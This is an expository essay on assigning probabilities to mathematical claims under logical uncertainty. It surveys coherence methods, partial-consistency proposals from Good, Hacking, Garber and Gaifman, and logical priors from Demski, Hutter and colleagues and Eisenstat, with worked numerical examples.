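The two methods differ mainly in the probability they give to both claims being false. At the nearest point, the probabilities of the two claims add up to exactly 1, so both being false gets probability 0, even though nobody has proved that either claim is true. This violates the rule that a reasoner should not be certain of anything without proof. Such results are typical of the method because the nearest allowed point always lies on the edge of the allowed set. Maximum entropy followed by updating gives a 29% probability to both being false, but it makes her less accurate if the second claim is true. It is the better choice if she had considered how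 the claims might be related and judged them independent. If she had never compared them, the 0.3 probability of both being true is an artefact of the method, and she has little reason to let it determine her new probabilities.

### Ranges too wide to use

Without symmetry or a similar assumption, the ranges are often uninformative. Nilsson notes that they widen quickly as the starting probabilities move away from certainty. Suppose a theorem follows from ten lemmas, and a referee is 90% confident of each. Each lemma has a 10% chance of being false, and in the worst case these chances do not overlap, so every world has a false lemma. The theorem could then be false in every world, or it could still be true for another reason, so its probability can be anything from 0 to 1. If the referee treated the lemmas as independent, she would give the theorem a probability of at least 0.9¹⁰, or about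 35%.

Halpern and Koller give a different kind of example in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. Someone knows that a bird flies with probability at least 90% and wants the probability that a red bird flies. She has no reason to think that colour matters, but the linear program allows every value from 0 to 1, because the red birds could all be among those that don't fly.

Maximum entropy gives definite answers, but they depend on which sentences are on the list. In another of Halpern and Koller's examples, someone knows nothing about whether an object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only sentence on her list, maximum entropy gives it a probability of 1/2. If she instead lists "red", "blue" and "green" and defines colourful as having at least one of these colours, seven of the eight combinations count as colourful, and the probability rises to 7/8.

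The digit example has the same problem. If we shorten the list to "p outputs 4", "the output is even" and C, there are three plausible worlds: the output is 4, it is another even digit, or it is odd. Maximum entropy divides the 0.3 equally between the first two, so output 4 gets 0.15 instead of 0.06. The range for output 4 is 0 to 0.3 with both lists.

Nearest-point repair also depends on which sentences the reasoner lists. Suppose she gave every digit probability 0.1 before she proved the lemma, and now wants to adjust both those probabilities and the 0.3 for C. If she lists the ten digits and C, the nearest coherent point gives C about 0.36. If she also lists "the output is even", at 0.5, C gets about 0.42. The extra sentence added no information, since its probability already followed from those of the digits, but the repair now counts any change to the even digits' total a second time.

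Halpern and Koller prove that if a method ignores irrelevant information and its answers survive every change of representation, including changes to the list, it can conclude essentially nothing beyond what the linear program already forces. They also show that such a method cannot include even a weak default assumption of independence, which number theorists routinely rely on. They propose accepting that the choice of vocabulary carries information, and requiring the same answers only under a limited class of changes. For program p, this makes the list of ten digits a more sensible starting point than "4 or not 4", because the reasoner knows that p outputs a digit and has no reason to single out 4.

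### Too many worlds

With n sentences there can be up to 2ⁿ worlds, so thirty sentences allow up to about a billion. Nilsson thought his exact methods could become impractical with a dozen or so sentences. He also assumed that one can tell which combinations of truth values are consistent. In arithmetic no program can always do this, so a reasoner has to rule out worlds using the relations she has proved, and she keeps some that are impossible.

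Checking coherence is hard even when all the relations are known and simple. Computer scientists call this problem *probabilistic satisfiability*. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for every case would also give fast algorithms for many famous problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The problem is still NP-complete when each relation involves at most two claims, although without probabilities it is easy to check whether such relations can all hold together.

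The proof uses a puzzle about a network of points, some of them joined by lines. The puzzle is whether one can colour every point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It becomes a question about coherence when each point is given three claims ("this point is red", and so on), each with probability 1/3. The only known relations between the claims are exclusions: no point has two colours, and joined points do not share a colour.

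If these probabilities are coherent, some world has positive weight. The three claims about any point exclude each other and their probabilities sum to 1, so exactly one of them is true in that world, which therefore describes a valid colouring. Conversely, we can turn a valid colouring into two more by changing red to green, green to blue and blue to red, once and then again. Giving each of the three colourings a weight of 1/3 gives every claim its required probability. So a fast test for coherence would also be a fast test for colourability. The proof uses only mutual exclusions, like the one between the two Hardy–Littlewood conjectures, so these alone are enough to make the problem hard.

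Many practical cases are easier. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a fast algorithm for cases where each relation connects two claims and the relations form no loops. They also showed that any coherent set of m probabilities can be produced by putting positive weight on at most m + 1 worlds. In the digit example, the only probability given in advance is the 0.3 for C, so two worlds are enough, such as output 4 with weight 0.3 and output 3 with weight 0.7.

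This makes it possible to solve large problems without writing out all the worlds. The usual technique, *column generation*, starts by solving the linear program for a few worlds. It then uses the solution to search for a missing world that would improve the answer, adds it, and repeats until no such world exists. The search can be hard, but quick approximate methods often find a suitable world, and an exact search is needed only to confirm that none is left. In 1999 Hansen and colleagues reported solving problems with up to 500 sentences. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) still describes column generation as a way to avoid listing every world. According to *Problema da Satisfatibilidade Probabilística (PSAT)*, a page from CCSL, a software centre at the University of São Paulo, difficulty varies sharply between problems of this kind, and solvers can handle some large ones efficiently.

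A reasoner with less time can work with only some of the worlds. Nilsson suggests rounding every probability to true or false, keeping the resulting world if it is consistent, and then adding others by reversing the least certain sentences first. He had not tested this on large examples. Leaving out plausible worlds can make the range too narrow and exclude values that the known relations allow. If she leaves out some of the relations instead, the range may be too wide, but it still contains every value that the full calculation would allow. Leaving out relations is therefore safer for someone who cannot check everything. One reasonable way to choose which to ignore is to require consistency only between claims whose connection she has noticed.

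## Asking for consistency only where a connection has been noticed

Suppose conjecture A implies conjecture B, but the proof would take forty pages and nobody has found it. The mathematician who gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.6 is already incoherent under ordinary probability theory. Several philosophers and statisticians have proposed more lenient theories, most of which keep the laws of probability but apply them only to relations the reasoner has found. These theories differ on what counts as finding a relation and what the reasoner should do after finding one.

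### Connections the reasoner has seen

Good's proposal is the simplest. He weakened the axiom that logically equivalent claims have equal probabilities, so that it applies only once the reasoner has seen that they are equivalent. Probabilities can then change through thinking alone, and he later called such probabilities "evolving" or "dynamic". For example, a chess player can see the whole board and knows the rules, which together determine the result of perfect play, but her confidence about who would win still changes as she analyses the position.

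When someone shows our mathematician the forty-page proof, the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) begins to apply to her. She can raise P(B), lower P(A) or do both, and Good's axioms do not determine which. She also did not have to look for the proof, since Good thought a rational person should weigh the effort of further thinking against its likely benefit.

Hacking's 1967 paper replaces logical possibility with *personal possibility*. A claim is possible for a person if she does not know it to be false. She must give probability 1 to what she knows, and if she knows that two claims exclude each other, her probability that one of them is true must be the sum of their probabilities. Hacking drops the assumption that people know the consequences of what they know. Someone can know A, that A implies B, and that B follows from those two facts, and still not know B because she has never put them together.

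The betting argument also becomes weaker, because she now has to avoid only losses that a bookie could guarantee without knowing more than she does. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* adds that some mathematical bets may never be settled. Someone might reasonably pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if someone proves the twin prime conjecture, and 30 cents for one that pays $1 if someone disproves it, because neither ticket will pay if the question is undecidable. A $1 ticket on "the conjecture is either true or false" pays at once, so it is worth the full dollar. The betting argument then shows only that the probabilities of two exclusive claims cannot add up to more than the probability that one of them is true, though they may add up to less.

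Hacking also noticed that the laws of probability apply to a person's opinions at a single time. It takes a further assumption to conclude that she should change them by Bayesian updating. That assumption is doubtful for a limited reasoner, because when she learns new evidence, she may notice a consequence of it that she had overlooked when she set her earlier probabilities.

### Implications as claims to be learned

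Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) offers a way to learn a proof by ordinary updating. Garber adds a new sentence for every pair of claims, "A implies B", and treats it as a single unit with its own probability, much like "it will rain tomorrow". The reasoner must be coherent about everything that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". One further condition gives "implies" some of its usual meaning:

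P(A and "A implies B") = P(A and B and "A implies B").

In other words, she gives no weight to worlds in which A is true and implies B, but B is false. She no longer has to know which implications hold. Garber proved that someone can meet all these requirements and still be unsure whether one claim implies another.

Here are two mathematicians who both give 0.7 to A, 0.6 to B and 0.4 to "A implies B":

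| A | B | "A implies B" | First mathematician | Second mathematician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| false | true | true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| false | false | true | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| true | true | false | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| true | false | false | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| false | true | false | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| false | false | false | 0.15 | 0.05 |

When they read the proof, both delete the last four rows and scale up the first three. The first mathematician's probability for A rises to 0.75, and for B to 0.875. The second's probability for A falls to 0.5, and for B rises to 0.625. Both sets of probabilities are now consistent with A implying B, and Garber's conditions allow A's probability to rise or fall. The conditions therefore explain how a physicist could become more confident in general relativity by learning that it implies the known motion of Mercury, but they don't explain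 why she should.

His single condition also doesn't give "implies" its full meaning. Someone could be certain that A implies B and that B implies C, and still give "A implies C" a probability of only 10%. Garber could add a condition to rule this out, but each addition makes the reasoner certain of more implications that she has not worked out. She already has to know everything that follows from "and", "or" and "not". That is a lot to ask, because the colouring puzzle in the previous section used only those words, and nobody knows a fast way to solve it for large networks.

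### A limited stock of sentences and deductions

In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman considers a reasoner with finitely many sentences and a restricted set of deductions. Her probabilities for those sentences must be coherent given the relations those deductions establish. She need not assign probabilities to other sentences, and she may treat two equivalent sentences as unrelated if her deductions do not prove them equivalent.

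For example, if our mathematician's deductions include only proofs of up to ten pages, they do not connect A and B, so her probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 are coherent. They become incoherent once she allows proofs of up to forty pages. Gaifman emphasised that subjective probabilities shift with context in this way. A new proof, or even a new question, changes the set of sentences and deductions she is considering, and she may then need different probabilities. Coherence within each set does not determine how she should revise her probabilities when she moves to another.

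Length of proof is one possible limit, and depth of sentence is another. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) classifies sentences by their depth, which is roughly how many phrases such as "for every number" and "there is a number" are nested inside one another. The method rewrites a sentence as a list of alternatives described to that depth and gives each alternative a probability. Two equivalent sentences can then have different probabilities, although the paper proves that probabilities for logically related sentences cannot be chosen arbitrarily.

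### Measuring incoherence instead of excusing it

In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane instead keep the ordinary standard of coherence, accept that people who are unsure about mathematics fall short of it, and measure by how much. One measure is the loss a bookie can guarantee per dollar staked. The student who gave 10% to a digit of π being a 7 could lose 90 cents on a $1 ticket if the digit was a 7. At 50% she would lose only 50 cents, so she would be less incoherent.

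This approach does not require a reasoner to be coherent before she starts to learn, and she can reduce her incoherence by Bayesian updating. Suppose a program outputs 1 on some fraction of its inputs. She has established that the fraction is either 0.3 or 0.5 and gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. The fraction is a mathematical constant, so these probabilities are incoherent. She now runs the program on ten randomly chosen inputs, and it outputs 1 three times. This result is about 2.3 times as likely if the fraction is 0.3 as if it is 0.5, so her probability for 0.3 rises to about 0.69. If 0.3 is correct, her guaranteed loss from buying a ticket that pays $1 if the fraction is 0.5, at the price she considers fair, falls from 50 cents to about 31.

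The calculation works because she knows how likely each sample would be under each hypothesis. The main criticism from Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science, is that the approach needs coherent probabilities for the evidence given each hypothesis. Random sampling supplies these, but it is perhaps not the most important or powerful way to learn about mathematics. If the evidence is a new proof that A implies B, our mathematician needs to know how likely such a proof was if A is true and if A is false, and no sampling procedure gives her those probabilities. Wyeth thinks that known or suspected mathematical facts should restrict what a reasoner expects even when her beliefs are seriously incoherent, and that the missing piece is an algorithm for doing this.

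### Christiano's algorithm and the cost of checking less

Paul Christiano's *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* (2014) proposes an algorithm for reasoning under logical uncertainty. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, the algorithm assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic, the standard language for formal mathematics, and updates them on observations. Christiano describes it as tractable, meaning that it needs a manageable amount of computation. He says the main difficulty is relaxing the requirement of logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner to meet it, while preserving useful inferences and correct updating.

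A small example shows why this is difficult. It uses a general technique from computer science, not Christiano's own conditions. A reasoner has proved that program p has at most one output. She considers four sentences: "p outputs 0", "p outputs 1", "p outputs 2", and D, which states that the output is one of those three numbers. She does not list the worlds for all four sentences at once. Instead, she checks them in small groups:

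1. For each group, she spreads a total weight of 1 over its plausible worlds.
2. If two groups share sentences, their weights must imply the same probabilities for those sentences and their combinations.
3. Among all the weights that pass, she chooses those that make the probabilities as even as possible.

For the third step she needs a measure of evenness. Notes published by MIRI report that Christiano suggested choosing starting probabilities by maximising a function that resembles entropy but adds up terms for sentences, not worlds. He had fully coherent probabilities in mind, but a sum of this kind also suits small groups because it does not require a list of worlds. If she counts each sentence and its negation equally, she gets the following results:

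| Sentences compared at once | Each of the three outputs | D | "p outputs 1", after learning that p does not output 0 | D, after learning the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Three | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Four | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When she compares only two sentences at a time, every check succeeds. Any two outputs exclude each other, and their probabilities add up to 1. Each output implies D and has the same probability as D. But the three outputs together have a probability of 1.5, which she would notice only by considering all of them. Comparing three sentences at a time corrects that total to 1, but the probability of D is still only 2/3, when it should equal the total.

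The errors become much worse when she runs the program far enough to rule out output 0. In her table for outputs 0 and 1, all the remaining weight is on output 1, so she becomes certain of it. She becomes equally certain of output 2 from her table for outputs 0 and 2, and certain that D is false from a third table. With groups of three, the contradiction is milder. She gives outputs 1 and 2 probability 1/2 each, but also gives D probability 1/2 when it should be 1. Only the full comparison gives an acceptable answer. A reasoner who relaxes consistency can therefore hold probabilities that look sensible until she learns something new.

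Small groups are attractive because checking them takes relatively little computation. A hundred sentences could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ worlds, or about 10³⁰. They form 161,700 groups of three, each with at most eight combinations, so the tables together have at most about 1.3 million entries. Larger groups reveal more contradictions but require more computation, so a practical method has to balance the two or use a better kind of check.

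Christiano also wanted physical observations to count as evidence about mathematics. His abstract describes mathematical theories as hidden structure that restricts what people observe. For instance, if three calculators of different makes show the same product for two large numbers, a person who sees them has good evidence about the product without doing any multiplication. The displays agree because they all depend on the same fact of arithmetic.

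### Implications that are suspected but not proved

The main objection to asking for consistency only where a connection is known is that mathematicians often suspect connections long before they can prove them. Suppose our mathematician has worked on A and B for years, gives A a probability of 0.7, and is 80% confident that A implies B. It would be strange for her to give B a probability of 0.1, since her suspicion ought to affect her opinion of B already, but Good's weakened axiom allows this until the implication is proved.

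Garber would reply by adding the suspicion to the list as a claim. The probability that A and "A implies B" are both true is at least 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5, and B is true whenever they both are. So B must have a probability of at least 0.5, which rules out 0.1. Its probability could still be as high as 1, because B might be true even if A doesn't imply it. Hacking's reasoner could do the same if she put the implication on her list and knew how implication works. But this restricts B's probability only if she gives the implication a probability above 0.3.

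This answers the objection as stated, but our mathematician still needs a source for the 80%. One source is the record of similar claims. MIRI's researchers treated this as a separate learning problem, in which a program observes many small computations and uses them to predict others. She could treat suspected implications the same way, but she would first have to decide which past suspicions resemble this one, and there may be very few.

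A half-finished proof gives a mathematician something more definite than a suspicion that two claims are connected. Suppose she gives A a probability of 0.7, and has proved that A implies B if a certain lemma L is true. She is 90% confident of L. The relation among A, L and B is fully proved, so even the stricter proposals apply to it, and B must have a probability of at least 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6. Mathematicians can often replace a vague suspicion with a proved connection to a smaller claim, but not when the suspicion rests on an analogy or on a sense that two problems are hard for the same reason.

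The objection is therefore decisive against the weakened axiom alone, but much less decisive against versions that give implications their own probabilities. Those versions still lack a method for setting the probabilities and revising them as work proceeds. The only fully developed candidate Wyeth knew of was logical induction, the betting-based method of Garrabrant and colleagues. He also considered whether a reasoner could use Bayesian updating at every level, including to decide what to think about and how to update, but he could not say which starting beliefs would make that process stabilize.

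### Proofs that may contain mistakes

Even a connection that someone has proved may not deserve complete confidence. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, defends unattainable ideals against critics such as Hacking. He argues that nobody is entirely free of wishful thinking, yet we think better of people the less they engage in it, and respect for logic could be an ideal of the same kind. But he also argues that someone who has proved a complicated theorem T, and has checked the proof several times, should still not bet her house against a nickel that T is correct, because she knows that she sometimes makes mistakes. If there is a small chance that she believes T falsely because of a mistake, there must be at least that chance that T is false.

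She might reply that her proof of T also proves that she has made no such mistake. Christensen tests this reply with an example. A trusted colleague tells her that somebody has been putting a drug in people's coffee. It makes 99% of those who take it prone to errors in reasoning, and the only effect they notice is unusually sweaty palms. She has just had coffee and her palms are sweaty. Her proof may still be perfect, since she could belong to the immune 1%, but she would be irrational to remain certain of it. Her reply doesn't justify certainty in this case, and it is no better when she has only slight reason for doubt.

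Full coherence forbids any such doubt about a theorem. A reasoner who only has to be coherent across her list of plausible worlds can include a world in which the proof is wrong and give it a small weight. If she thinks the proof that A implies B has a 1% chance of containing a fatal error, she can consider A more probable than B, but by at most 0.01. The proposals above can accommodate Christensen's argument if they treat a noticed connection as very probable instead of certain.

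Christensen's argument creates more problems for measures of incoherence. Raising the person's confidence in T from 99% to 100% would reduce the loss a bookie could guarantee, and so bring her closer to coherence. But it would also make her less rational if she has reason to doubt her own reasoning. Christensen concludes that coming closer to coherence is not always an improvement.

### Facts that nobody has put together

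In *Logical omniscience*, a 2026 blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that theories of this sort address the right problem. He first sets aside cases where the uncertainty is about words. Someone who walks outside in a T-shirt may know that it is above 10 degrees Celsius but say she doesn't know whether it is above 50 degrees Fahrenheit, the same temperature, only because she is unsure of the Fahrenheit scale.

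Schwarz's main example is a chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Afterwards, someone explains that the opponent's bishop can move to a certain square, leaving her only two replies, both of which lose. The player already knew every step but had not put the steps together. Schwarz describes this as a failure to reach information she had, rather than as ignorance. Saying that she gave some probability to an impossible world in which her move was safe does not seem to describe that failure. He asks what such a world would be like, and whether, for instance, the bishop would be unable to make that move.

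That question does not arise for plausible worlds, because they only label sentences true or false. But the example is a serious problem for Garber. The player knows the separate facts, and the conclusion follows from them by "and", "or" and "not", so Garber's conditions require her to know that the move is unsafe. Hacking can allow for her mistake, since his reasoner may know two facts without combining them, but he does not explain which combinations she will miss.

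Some philosophers divide a person's beliefs into fragments, each available in different circumstances. Schwarz finds this more promising but still too crude, because people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight. A limit on the number of deductive steps, as in Gaifman's approach, would match that pattern better. It would not account for the other failures Schwarz mentions, such as information stored in a form that is hard to convert or stored where the person does not think to look. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* likewise treats fragmentation and the processing of stored representations as separate explanations of why people miss consequences of their beliefs.

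Whether this counts against the proposals depends on their purpose. If they are standards for judging a set of probabilities, they need not describe how a mind stores information, because the probabilities can be checked without knowing that. Schwarz's complaint has more force if the aim is to build or predict a reasoner, because the results depend mostly on the list of noticed connections, which the theory takes as given. He would like a model that drops the assumption of instant access without depending on the details of a particular mind. He is not sure that one exists, since failures of retrieval may have no simple pattern at that level of generality.

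## Probability distributions over all complete theories

A list of noticed connections covers only the sentences a reasoner has thought about. Another approach starts by assigning a probability to every sentence of a formal language. The reasoner then learns mathematics by conditioning on each theorem as people prove it. The distribution it holds before seeing any mathematical evidence is called a *logical prior*.

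### Coherence for infinitely many sentences

A complete theory labels every sentence in the language true or false, while a world on a finite list does so for only a few. Gaifman showed in 1964 that any coherent set of probabilities for all the sentences corresponds to a distribution over complete theories. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the theories that contain it.

To see why, number the sentences s₁, s₂, s₃, … and divide a total weight of 1 between s₁ and its negation according to their probabilities. Then divide each part between s₂ and its negation, so that "s₁ and s₂" gets the weight P(s₁ and s₂), and continue down the list. Because P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), the pieces always add up to the part they came from. Each infinite sequence of choices describes one theory, and contradictory sequences get no weight because contradictions have probability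 0.

Some of the remaining theories contain every individual case of a general claim and also the claim's negation. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but has no proof. Then some consistent theory contains "4 is the sum of two primes", "6 is the sum of two primes" and so on for every larger even number, along with "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes". Any proof of a contradiction would be finite, so it could use only finitely many of these cases, and those do not rule out a larger exception.

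*Gaifman's condition* gives such theories no weight. It requires the probability of "every number has property Q" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Coherence alone requires only that the first probability be no larger than the second. The difference matters for learning, because

P(all cases given the first n) = P(all cases) / P(first n cases).

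Suppose a reasoner initially gives a universal claim a probability of 10%. After she sees that its first n cases hold, her confidence in the claim is 10% divided by the probability she initially gave to all n cases holding. Under Gaifman's condition, that initial probability falls towards 10% as n grows, so her confidence approaches 100%. Without the condition, the initial probability might level off at 25%, and her confidence would never rise above 40% however many cases she saw.

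### Demski's random theories

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), defines a prior by describing a way to generate a theory at random:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with a higher chance for shorter sentences.
2. Keep it if it is consistent with every sentence kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

The prior probability of a sentence is the probability that it is among the kept sentences. Demski draws sentences by choosing each symbol at random under the rules of grammar. The notes published by MIRI use a simpler rule, in which each extra character halves a sentence's chance of selection. For questions about arithmetic, one can start with the axioms already among the kept sentences.

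This procedure produces coherent probabilities. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent collection, so over infinitely many draws it is certain to be added. The second step always rejects a refutable sentence. If A implies B and the procedure has kept A, anything that contradicts B also contradicts A, so B can never be ruled out and is eventually added. B is therefore at least as probable as A.

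A toy language with six sentences illustrates the procedure. "A", "not A", "B" and "not B" each have a 20% chance of selection, and the longer sentences "A implies B" and "A and not B" each have a 10% chance. If the first draw is "A implies B" and the second is "not B", the procedure keeps both. It must then reject "A", so the result is the theory in which both A and B are false. The table gives the probability of each outcome after each possible first draw.

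| First sentence | Chance | Both true | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| not A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| not B | 0.2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A implies B | 0.1 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| A and not B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.2375 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.2375 |

In the fifth row, the four short sentences are equally likely to be drawn next. Drawing A makes both claims true, and drawing "not B" makes both false. Drawing B leaves A open, and drawing "not A" leaves B open. The open claim is then equally likely to be true or false. Over all the rows, A has a probability of about 54%, B about 46%, and "A implies B" about 70%.

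"Only A" is more probable than "only B" because the language has a sentence for "A and not B" but none for "B and not A". Demski's prior is generally sensitive to wording, which makes it poor at using known frequencies. Suppose exactly one of three claims a, b and c is true, but the procedure usually settles a first, then "exactly one of the three is true", and only then b and c. Among the theories where exactly one is true, a is true in half, and b and c are each true in a quarter. Someone who knew nothing else about the claims would give each a probability of one third. The prior is consistent with the proved total, so the probabilities of "101 is prime", "102 is prime" and so on up to 200 would still add up to 21. Sentence length would influence how it divides that total.

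No program can carry out the second step exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation searches for a contradiction for a limited time after each draw and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. It stops when the collection contains either the sentence of interest or its negation, then starts a new collection with a slightly longer time limit. Its estimate is the proportion of completed collections that contain the sentence of interest. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so undetected ones become rare as the time limit grows, and the estimate converges to the prior.

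The program cannot also provide a guaranteed margin of error. A program that computed every probability to within ten percentage points would put theorems at 90% or more and refutable sentences at 10% or less. It would then separate the two, which no program can do. So the estimate for a theorem may be badly wrong for a long time before it approaches 100%, and Demski's result gives no bound on how long.

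*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version that draws programs instead of sentences. Each program can print infinitely many sentences, so one draw can add all the induction axioms of Peano arithmetic, which no single sentence of arithmetic can replace. The change also raised hopes that the prior would predict observations as well as Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that favours short programs which fit the data. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that the prior falls short of this, but offers only a proof sketch with an acknowledged gap.

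### The prior of Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther

Demski's prior does not satisfy Gaifman's condition. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, its negation could be the first sentence drawn, and no proof would ever refute it. If the chance of drawing the negation first is one in a million, the conjecture's probability cannot exceed 99.9999%, even though the prior assigns probability 1 to every individual case.

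Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther wanted a prior that could confirm universal claims. Their *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) combines Gaifman's condition with a *Cournot condition*, which prevents the prior from ruling out possible sentences in advance. They assign probabilities to interpretations, which are complete descriptions of what exists and which sentences are true, and derive the probabilities of sentences from these. To satisfy Gaifman's condition, they use interpretations in which every false universal claim fails for something the language can name. One can then list the sentences that are true in at least one such interpretation, choose for each one an interpretation that makes it true, and give the choices weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that every sentence on the list has a positive probability.

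This works well for "all ravens are black". The claim starts with a positive probability, which by the formula above approaches 1 as we observe more black ravens. For arithmetic, however, Gaifman's condition is too strong. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the axioms prove every case, so every case has probability 1 and the condition gives the conjecture probability 1 too. The same reasoning extends to more complicated sentences, so every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one 0.

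Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true arithmetic sentences. A program that approximated these probabilities would yield such a formula, so a limited reasoner cannot use the prior. Even a reasoner that could use it would have no uncertainty about arithmetic for evidence to reduce.

### The Sawin–Demski theorem

A compromise would be a program that approaches certainty only about simple universal truths. A *Π1 sentence* has the form "for every n, this check succeeds", where a program can carry out the check for any given n. Goldbach's conjecture and "program p never stops" are examples. A single failed check refutes a Π1 sentence. A *Π2 sentence* has the form "for every n there is an m such that this check succeeds". The twin prime conjecture is an example, since it claims that for every n there is a pair of twin primes above n. Finding a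 pair above 1,000 confirms the case n = 1,000, but no finite search can show that a case fails.

Sawin and Demski proved that the compromise has a serious drawback. According to the abstract of their 2014 MIRI report, a method that converges to certainty about true Π1 sentences, and has some plausible coherence properties, must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

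The proof can use a sentence that refers to itself, which Gödel's methods make possible. Suppose a program produces new estimates every day, the estimates converge to coherent probabilities, and the estimate for every true Π1 sentence approaches 1. Let S be the sentence "the estimate for S is below 1% on infinitely many days". S is a Π2 sentence because it means that for every day there is a later day on which the estimate is below 1%.

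1. Suppose S is false. Then from some day N onwards, the estimate for S is always at least 1%.
2. "From day N onwards, the estimate for S is at least 1%" is then a true Π1 sentence, so its probability approaches 1.
3. That sentence implies that S is false. By coherence, the estimate for S must approach 0, which contradicts the first step.
4. So S is true, and its estimate falls below 1% on infinitely many days. Since the estimates converge, their limit is at most 1%.

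The argument also works with any smaller percentage. It shows that no method can meet all five of these demands: a program can compute the estimates, the estimates converge, their limit is coherent, the limit gives true Π1 sentences probability 1, and it doesn't give true Π2 sentences probabilities near 0. Hutter and his colleagues give up computable estimates, while Demski's prior doesn't give all true Π1 sentences probability 1.

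Demski's choice seems better for a limited reasoner. Never becoming more than 95% confident in Goldbach's conjecture does little harm, but near-certainty that a true sentence is false could do a lot. However, the proof does not show that this error would occur with any natural conjecture, because S is an artificial sentence about the program's own estimates.

### Updating on the theorems found so far

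Conditioning on a theorem does not change a fully coherent prior, which already gives the theorem probability 1. To learn from proofs, a reasoner needs a weaker prior, such as one that a program can compute and that is coherent only about "and", "or" and "not". She can then condition on each theorem as the deductive process outputs it. She must give every theorem a positive probability in advance, because she cannot condition on a sentence with probability 0.

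Suppose a mathematician uses the overall probabilities from the toy language and then sees a proof that A implies B. She removes the "only A" outcome and scales up the others. Her probability for A falls from 54% to 34%, and her probability for B rises from 46% to 66%. A fall like this can be reasonable. For example, the axiom of choice implies that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Many people become less confident in the axiom when they learn this, because they find it hard to believe.

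But B may be a theorem she has not yet seen. In that case "A implies B" is true whether or not A is, and it should not count against A. If someone then shows her the proof of B, her probability for A goes back up to 51%. Until then, her probability for A is too low because of a statement that is true and properly proved.

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* (Demski, 2016) shows how to use this effect for manipulation. The simplest version of the proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant. Let x be any sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

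1. There is a theorem t whose probability, given x, is at most 1/2. If there were no such theorem, then every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2. A program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible.
2. The manipulator shows her a proof of "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is.
3. Before the update, the odds of x are P(x)/P(not x). The new theorem rules out only the cases in which x is true and t is false, so the odds become P(x and t)/P(not x). Since P(x and t) is at most half of P(x), the odds fall by at least half.
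4. Her new probabilities meet the same conditions as the old ones, so the manipulator can find another theorem and repeat the process.

If the probability of x starts at 50%, one such theorem lowers it to 33% or less, a second to 20% or less, and ten to below 0.1%. Theorems of the form "not x implies t" raise it in the same way. If x is undecidable, the manipulator can alternate between the two kinds of theorem forever, so her probability never converges, although everything he tells her is true. If x does have a proof or a refutation, he can make her as confident as he likes in the wrong answer until she finds that proof or refutation.

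Demski had earlier proposed that the reasoner should update on "t is provable" instead of t, so that she would change her mind only in ways her earlier self would have endorsed. He had left open whether her probabilities would then converge. In 2016 he showed that updating this way changes the conditions under which manipulation works but does not prevent it.

*No Good Logical Conditional Probability* presents a related problem for coherent probabilities that assign probability 1 only to provable sentences. An infinite collection of statements that count as evidence for a sentence can form a theory that does not prove the sentence but still raises its conditional probability to 1.

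Demski worried that mathematicians might mislead themselves through their choice of which proofs to look at next. This concerned him more than deliberate manipulation, which is an unlikely threat. He hoped for a prior that only someone with more computing power than the reasoner could manipulate, but thought such a result unlikely.

A colleague at MIRI suggested that the mistake was to ignore how the theorems were selected. A person who sees only blue balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether they were picked at random or for their colour. Similarly, a mathematician who expects to see theorems that count against x has less reason to change her mind when she sees them. As of 2016, Demski had not found a good way to model this.

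### Eisenstat's answer

Sam Eisenstat later found a prior that resists manipulation. Demski described it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). The construction draws sentences at random as Demski's original procedure does, but rejects a sentence only if the rules for "and", "or" and "not" are enough to derive a contradiction. A program can check this with truth tables, so it can compute the prior to any desired accuracy, though the checks may take exponential time.

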